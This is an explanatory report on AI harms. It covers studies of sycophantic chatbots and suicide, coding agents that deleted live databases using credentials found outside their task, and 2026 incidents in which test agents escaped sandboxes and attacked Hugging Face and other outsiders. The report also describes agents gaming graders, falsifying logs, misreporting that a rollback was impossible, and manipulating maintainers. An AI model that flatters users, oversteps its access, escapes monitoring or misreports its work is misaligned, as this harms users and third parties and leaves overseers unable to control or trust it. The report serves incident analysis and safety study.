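Good evidence supports the first part of this mechanism, that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up than those who got non-sycophantic answers. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. A thumbs-up button would therefore have rewarded the harmful answers, although the experiments tested personal conflicts, which are very different from suicidal crises.

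Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, searched 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

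*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested the feedback loop more directly by running eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. All the models reinforced delusions to some degree, and they offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the places where one was appropriate. Because the user's messages were scripted, the test could not show whether the models' answers would have worsened a real person's delusions.

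A randomised trial is the best way to find that out. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, and for personal or other topics. Participants who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have caused loneliness or resulted from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and it was far too small to measure an effect on suicide.

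### More than a million users a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the two groups may overlap. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the figures could change considerably as its methods improve.

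These figures show how many people could be affected, but not whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, and about one person in ten worldwide used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. If users had the same suicide rate as everyone else, roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. This is only a rough guide, because users are not a random sample of the world's population. Still, it shows that even a long list of users who died by suicide is not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot caused harm.

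It also means that a small effect would matter. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 5%, it would cause or prevent about 3,500 deaths a year. Either effect would be hard to see in a single case.

### Why one death proves so little

Uber could simulate the Tempe crash with its new software. Lawyers can likewise send Adam's messages to a different model and see how it answers. But they cannot find out what Adam would have written back, or what he would have done that spring without a chatbot.

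His long history of suicidal thoughts makes the question harder to answer. Someone with that history is at higher risk with or without a chatbot, and may also be more vulnerable to one that agrees with those thoughts. If his condition was getting worse for other reasons, that could explain both his heavier use of ChatGPT and the rise in self-harm flags. The transcripts give investigators more evidence than they have after most suicides, but they cover only his conversations with the chatbot.

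The law requires less than scientific proof of causation. BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use* explains that the court will consider whether the alleged failures were a "substantial factor" in the death. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not automatically clear OpenAI.

### People whom chatbots help

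Lawsuits also give a one-sided sample, because nobody sues over a suicide that a chatbot helped to prevent. In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 (3%) said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence, since the students were existing users and judged the effect themselves, but the number is not trivial. Tuovinen's *Death by AI* also cites research on whether virtual companions could ease loneliness and so reduce the risk of early death.

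The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave access to Therabot for four weeks to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, while 104 others waited. Among the depressed participants who used it, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, far more than among those who waited. However, clinicians and researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. ChatGPT users have no such supervision, so the trial is stronger evidence for careful use of chatbots in treatment than for use of ChatGPT.

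### What OpenAI changed, and how later models score

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers and announce even small updates. These promises address gaps in its earlier checks, but they will work only if managers are willing to delay a model that users like.

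Users made that harder when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. In September 2025, it introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager shows signs of acute distress. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The newer models scored better on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers to 14.5% of questions designed to provoke them, while GPT-5 did so less than 6% of the time. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and tested it on over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the first version of GPT-5.

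The 9% figure comes from deliberately hard conversations, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT mishandles conversations about suicide in general. OpenAI also chose the cases, defined the right behaviour and graded the answers with its own software. The experts who helped assess the models' answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

A more recent death suggests that the problem may not have ended with GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. He also alleges that when Mathias asked in late March whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. No court has tested these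 claims. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by the time of that conversation, so Mathias was presumably talking to one of its successors.

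## AI coding agents that deleted live data, 2025 and 2026

An AI coding agent runs commands on a computer, often with nobody checking each step, whereas a chatbot can harm someone only through what it writes. Careful programmers let the agent work on a test copy of their system, often called staging, and keep it away from production, the live system that customers use. Between July 2025 and October 2026, people repeatedly reported that an agent had deleted live data during a job that should never have touched it.

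### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an American company whose agent builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was testing the agent for 12 days, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database anyway.

The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. In a later post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

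Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed two days later that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), Masad announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent could only plan. The first fix addresses the latent condition, which was that the agent could reach the live database while doing development work. Lemkin's instruction was therefore the only barrier, and a model can fail to follow an instruction.

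### PocketOS, step by step

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the accident.

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a popular AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging system. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one program uses to reach another. Without being asked to delete anything, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

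To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage.

The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. It later explained that it had guessed this would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. The volume held the live database. Railway's software did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

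Crane lost access to the recent backups along with the data. He quotes a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, staff at rental offices had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

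Railway then recovered everything, two days after the deletion according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). By Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Early summaries therefore overstate the loss, including the OECD's machine-written registry entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The harm was a weekend of disruption for many small businesses and a lot of manual work.

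Railway had a warning eleven days earlier. On 13 April, another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong live volume with the same kind of request. The post does not mention AI. A Railway employee replied that the company's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but that requests from programs took effect at once. The employee called the deletion permanent, and the thread later closed automatically as "solved". For Railway, this was one of Reason's free lessons, although the customer lost the volume.

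### The dispute over fault

Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor, and left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He objected that one request could destroy live data, that every Railway token gave full access, and that Railway kept backups in the same place as the data they protected.

Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some that worked for only one project, but conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both sides agree that the token could do far more than its job required, but they disagree about who should have noticed. One customer in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, thought people would be fine if they didn't leave such a token in "a random file like this guy did". The thread also includes a request for tokens with tighter limits.

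The case against Cursor is harder to judge. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that he had also written safety rules for the project. But the rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that records versions of code, so it did not cover deleting a Railway volume. Crane's better evidence is that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in the mode that should stop agents from acting without approval.

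Anthropic's share of the responsibility is for the model's behaviour. The agent took a key it hadn't been given for this job and used it to do something nobody had requested. An employee who did that would be expected to explain it, even at a company with careless security. Models crossed more serious boundaries in 2026 when they left their test environments.

Of the four parties, Railway could have prevented the harm most easily. Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo it. The delay would also have protected the customer of 13 April, whom no improvement to Cursor or Claude could have helped. Railway (2026) announced in its product news of 1 May that it now delayed these deletions too, and gave the agent's deletion of a live database as the reason.

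### Other people, the same accident

The evidence for the other cases varies a good deal, and in one of them AI may have played no part.

| Case | What the agent did | What people had arranged | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a freeze | No automatic separation of test from live data | The user and Replit's chief executive |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live environment | An engineer's account with too many permissions | Four unnamed people; Amazon disputes that AI was the cause |
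| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Removed a whole live system | Two projects in one set-up, no review of commands, a restore nobody had fully tested | The owner |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted live storage with a key it found | An account-wide key, no confirmation step, backups that a deletion could hide | The founder and the host |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Gave a live database to a tool that needed a disposable one | Direct access to live data, no approval step | One Reddit user |
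| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Followed links out of a test folder into live files | No remote backup | Apparently one developer |
| Swedish television series, October 2026 | Disputed | A backup that failed | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster denies it |

The fullest account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database* by Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers. Terraform uses a state file to track what already exists. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the live system and began to build a second one. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates.

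Grigorev then copied the old state file across, and the agent replaced the new one with it. The agent then used Terraform to destroy everything listed in that file, which included the live system and its two and a half years of students' work. This also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data 24 hours later, including 1,943,200 rows in a single table.

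The agent had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He calls the accident "my fault". This account is his alone, but he is unlikely to have invented a story that makes him look careless.

The July 2026 case also involved mistaking a live database for a disposable one. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a live database to repair a hobby website. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, which it wipes before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them vanished entirely because the outdated files it rebuilt from did not mention them. Backups and other sources supplied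 most of the lost content. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of the case, but all three trace back to the same Reddit post.

An AI coding agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test environment. The environment contained junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted their contents, including the project's version history. It deleted about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone watching the screen to save much. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises a TechRadar article, so the two are not independent sources, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly".

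The television case has the weakest evidence. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had erased it. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, notes that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports that TV4 later blamed human error and a failed backup. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 denied that a rogue agent was responsible. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again for 2027. Human error could include giving an agent too much access, but nobody has confirmed that an agent was involved.

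### Amazon's account of Kiro

Amazon is the only large company in the table to have published a rebuttal. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said AI was not the cause. The event affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

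These accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person asked for a modest change may be less likely to start by deleting everything. Both accounts also call for some caution, since the four people are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked who was using it, which gave engineers a reason to use it.

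### Slip or mistake

Reason's test is whether the action departed from the plan or the plan itself was wrong. Investigators have to infer an agent's plan from its commands and messages, because they can't be sure that its later account of what it intended is accurate.

Some deletions look like slips, in which the agent had a sensible plan but typed the command incorrectly. Docker, a software company that sells tools for isolating agents, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named with a single tilde (~). When it later tried to delete the folder, it left out the quotation marks around the name. The command line treats an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the command wiped the home folder instead.

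The PocketOS deletion was a mistake because the agent deleted the volume it meant to delete, but its plan was based on a false belief about what that volume held. The case of the 48,000 files was probably a mistake too, because the agent applied a wrong assumption to every link. The surviving description of the website case fits either a slip or a mistake. It was a slip if the agent planned to use a disposable database and supplied the wrong address, and a mistake if it treated the live database as safe to use for this purpose.

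The difference affects which defence works. An "are you sure?" prompt can catch a slip, but an agent acting on a false belief will confirm. It needs new information, such as a message that the volume contains live data and that customers used it a minute ago.

Requiring a person's approval does not always prevent data loss. An engineer at Mergify, a software company, describes an agent that asked before cleaning up old working folders. The engineer replied "yeah go ahead" without thinking about what the request covered. The agent had used an override for the first folder, where it was necessary, and then applied it to all the rest, destroying unsaved work in multiple folders. After enough harmless requests, people approve the next one out of habit, a small-scale form of automation complacency.

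### Why the apologies explain little

Several of these agents wrote apologies. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and rated the disaster 95 out of 100. The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had broken, and Crane presented the list as a confession.

A language model writes such an answer as it writes any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. When an angry user asks why it broke the rules, and its context includes those rules, a list of broken rules fits very well, whether or not the rules influenced the original command. Investigators can use the logs to check the commands it reports, but not the motives it gives.

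The PocketOS confession also has gaps. The agent admitted to breaking the rule about git commands, which did not literally apply, but the passage Crane quotes does not mention that it took a token from an unrelated file, arguably the most important thing it did. Replit's agent was plainly wrong about the rollback in the same conversation in which it explained itself. In a later case, Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's home folder and wrote "Sorry, typo", which would make the deletion a slip. But according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent thought the folder was a temporary backup, which would make it a mistake.

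The apologies do have one use: they alert the developer quickly, which is valuable where the host can still undo a deletion. In the website case, the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that the database was gone.

### Fixes that stayed where they were made

Most of the companies involved made changes afterward. Replit separated its databases in 2025, and by October it kept deleted ones for seven days, according to Palmer (2025). Railway began delaying deletions, including those of backups. Grigorev stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands and now restores a backup automatically every night to check that it works. Amazon told The Stack that it had added safeguards.

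But each fix protected only the users of one product or one person's website. Replit's separation of test from live data did not protect a company using Cursor on Railway nine months later. The problem was not confined to Anthropic's models either. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity agent describes losing a whole database during a password reset, and *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* blames OpenAI's Codex for the loss of about 240 gigabytes of files. Each report is a single user's account, though it would be odd if only one company's agents made this error.

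Database tools are part of the reason. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writing for the company behind Prisma, calls these accidents failures of the tools, not the agents. For decades, database tools have been designed for expert users and have protected live data mainly with warnings. When a warning stops an automated run, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its job uses that option. Prisma's documentation did warn users against giving the live and shadow databases the same address. Prisma's new version has no shadow database and no command to reset everything.

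Madden has a product to sell, and his argument understates the agents' role, since the PocketOS agent had to search for a key before any tool could fail. But the 13 April deletion supports his argument, because a person ran into the same hazard on the same service.

The other reason is convenience. Madden admits that giving an agent the password to a live database is bad practice and that "lots of us do it anyway", especially on small projects. An agent with narrow permissions keeps stopping to ask for access, while one with broad permissions usually finishes the job, so developers don't see the risk until the agent deletes something. Prisma's redesign cannot remove this risk either because, as Madden concedes, no tool can stop a program that has the password from connecting directly and running any command.

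## AI models that broke into real systems during tests, 2026

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their models had broken into strangers' systems during safety tests. The tests measured how well a model could hack, so the developers left out some of the safeguards they build into public versions. These cases differ from those of the coding agents that deleted live data, which damaged systems their users had given them access to.

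On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Both cases fit Reason's idea of an organisational accident, because many earlier decisions made them possible. But the models also went well beyond the tasks they were given. The main dispute is whether the models' behaviour was misalignment, meaning action against their developers' intentions, or only the result of badly built tests.

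### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The company tests its agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no direct route to the internet. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, an internal store that they all shared. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes, added their own, and began using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

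| Date | Warning | Who saw it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Agents used the message board and the internet | An internal team | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | Security responders | Traced the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The store had crashed, and an intruder had administrator access | Incident responders | Rebuilt the store and blocked the flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
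| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI staff | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Security responders | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. One likely reason is that a hacking test sets off the same alarms as a hacker, so an alert seems harmless once responders have traced it to a test. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

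Information also failed to spread within the company. The responders in June knew that agents were using the store as a message board, but more than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance. Barry Turner found the same pattern in British disasters half a century earlier.

The crash in early July was the best chance to prevent the attack. Responders found clear evidence of a break-in and fixed the flaw that allowed it, but the fix didn't change the agents' tendency to look for flaws. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Some of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use.

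Between 11 and 13 July, agents used login details that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's servers. They also copied four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

OpenAI learned of the attack almost by accident on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the break-in to its systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

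Agents went from running a first command to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, but warnings had been accumulating for more than six weeks. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before July, it had used such monitoring mainly on internal coding work, not on research tests.

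### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit known flaws in software. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given the agents an unusually long time to work, and those that worked longer were more likely to join the board.

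Training had encouraged this behaviour. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were impossible because of mistakes in them, and agents sometimes earned a reward by exploiting the training environment instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI later found that such probing had increased during a training run for the research model that did most of the damage. In Reason's terms, the impossible tasks and the misplaced rewards were latent conditions.

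OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

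Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed that the scoring program would read their records to check how they had got it, and they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. OpenAI describes the motive as a search for solutions online, but in both accounts the agents wanted to cheat on the test.

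Many agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. This was a violation in Reason's sense, if a machine can commit one. Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

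The outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover the missed warnings or OpenAI's own investigation, so the history of who saw what depends on OpenAI's account.

### Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner

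Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests.

In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which gave Claude a false reason to think that everything it reached was fictional. The machines in Irregular's exercises could reach the internet, and neither company noticed the open connection. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies but doesn't say who misunderstood what. Anthropic also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so Claude had no list of targets to check against.

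The four incidents took place in seven test runs:

| Model | Runs | What led it astray | What it did | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally disabled its target and could not quit | Took over an outside system and read one person's data | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Copied user data and, in the worst run, deleted an account | In the worst run, it lost access |
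| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It looked for a way in through a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic does not mention anyone stopping a run. It admits that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

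The Opus 4.6 case is the clearest example of an operational failure. After disabling its target, the model tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It started looking elsewhere and reached an outside system only after the first attempt failed.

Anthropic missed this case at first. Its July search used an AI agent to look for suspicious runs among 141,006, but it left out a group of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's outside review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The only incidents it rated as serious were the four already known, which is reassuring, although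 the reviewer was the same kind of model as those under review.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the three incidents it knew about "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) In its written reasoning, Claude repeatedly described the real systems as simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed they were. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped on its own.

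In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment and described two forms of misalignment. The first was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The second was recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

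Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but rarely did so while pursuing its plan, which suggests biased reasoning. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence likely to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

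Anthropic's researchers then used resampling to find out what would have changed the models' behaviour. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it, and ran the model from that point many times.

| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which it carried on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
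| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
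| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | 0% |

"Carried on" means something slightly different for each model, so the percentages are comparable only within a model.

The Mythos 5 results are the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. With the added signs, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked just as often. If a false belief fully explained the attacks, weakening it should have reduced them. However, a model that says its target "might be real" may still think a simulation is more likely. A plain statement did stop the model from using its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

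Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission, but not to evidence about whether the company was real. In Reason's terms, this looks like a mistake, because the plan rested on a wrong assumption that the model hardly ever checked.

When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the internal research model had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision was lucky. The model might still have stopped later, but the optimism in July had rested on this one event. When replays included a command for ending a broken test without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

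Another experiment casts doubt on the simplest remedy, which is to explain in the prompt which systems are in scope. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the scope immediately before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In July Anthropic thought that Claude would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had explained the scope, but a sentence at the start of a run with almost 1,900 actions might have had little effect by the end. Anthropic did not replay the whole run with such a sentence in place.

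Resampling has limits. The model continues from a transcript that already contains its earlier bad behaviour, which may make it more likely to behave badly again. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. It found hints that Mythos 5 sometimes had doubts it did not write down, but calls that evidence weak.

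### Newer models, and why Mythos 5 was worse

Anthropic built two simulations with similar traps to test other models from the start of a task. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. The other gave models ordinary technical jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted escape |
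| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5. But in the capture-the-flag exercise they did somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the figures are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving.

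Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such situations occur in normal use. The models also took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. They were right about the simulations, so no real harm was done, but the habit is still unsafe because Mythos 5 justified its actions on the real internet in the same way.

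Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a training decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, the first partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it had weak evidence that they made models lazy. It released the second version, which employees found much more usable, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests.

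Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out those tasks. OpenAI had made a similar choice in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, partly because trial users liked it. Both companies gave more weight to people's preference for a model than to weak signs of a problem with its behaviour.

All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR does not appear to have published any findings from it by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, so it is no substitute for that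 investigation.

### Similar incidents at other laboratories

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering what had happened. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation.

AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there. Scientific American reports that the maintainer targeted by one agent rejected its code, and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

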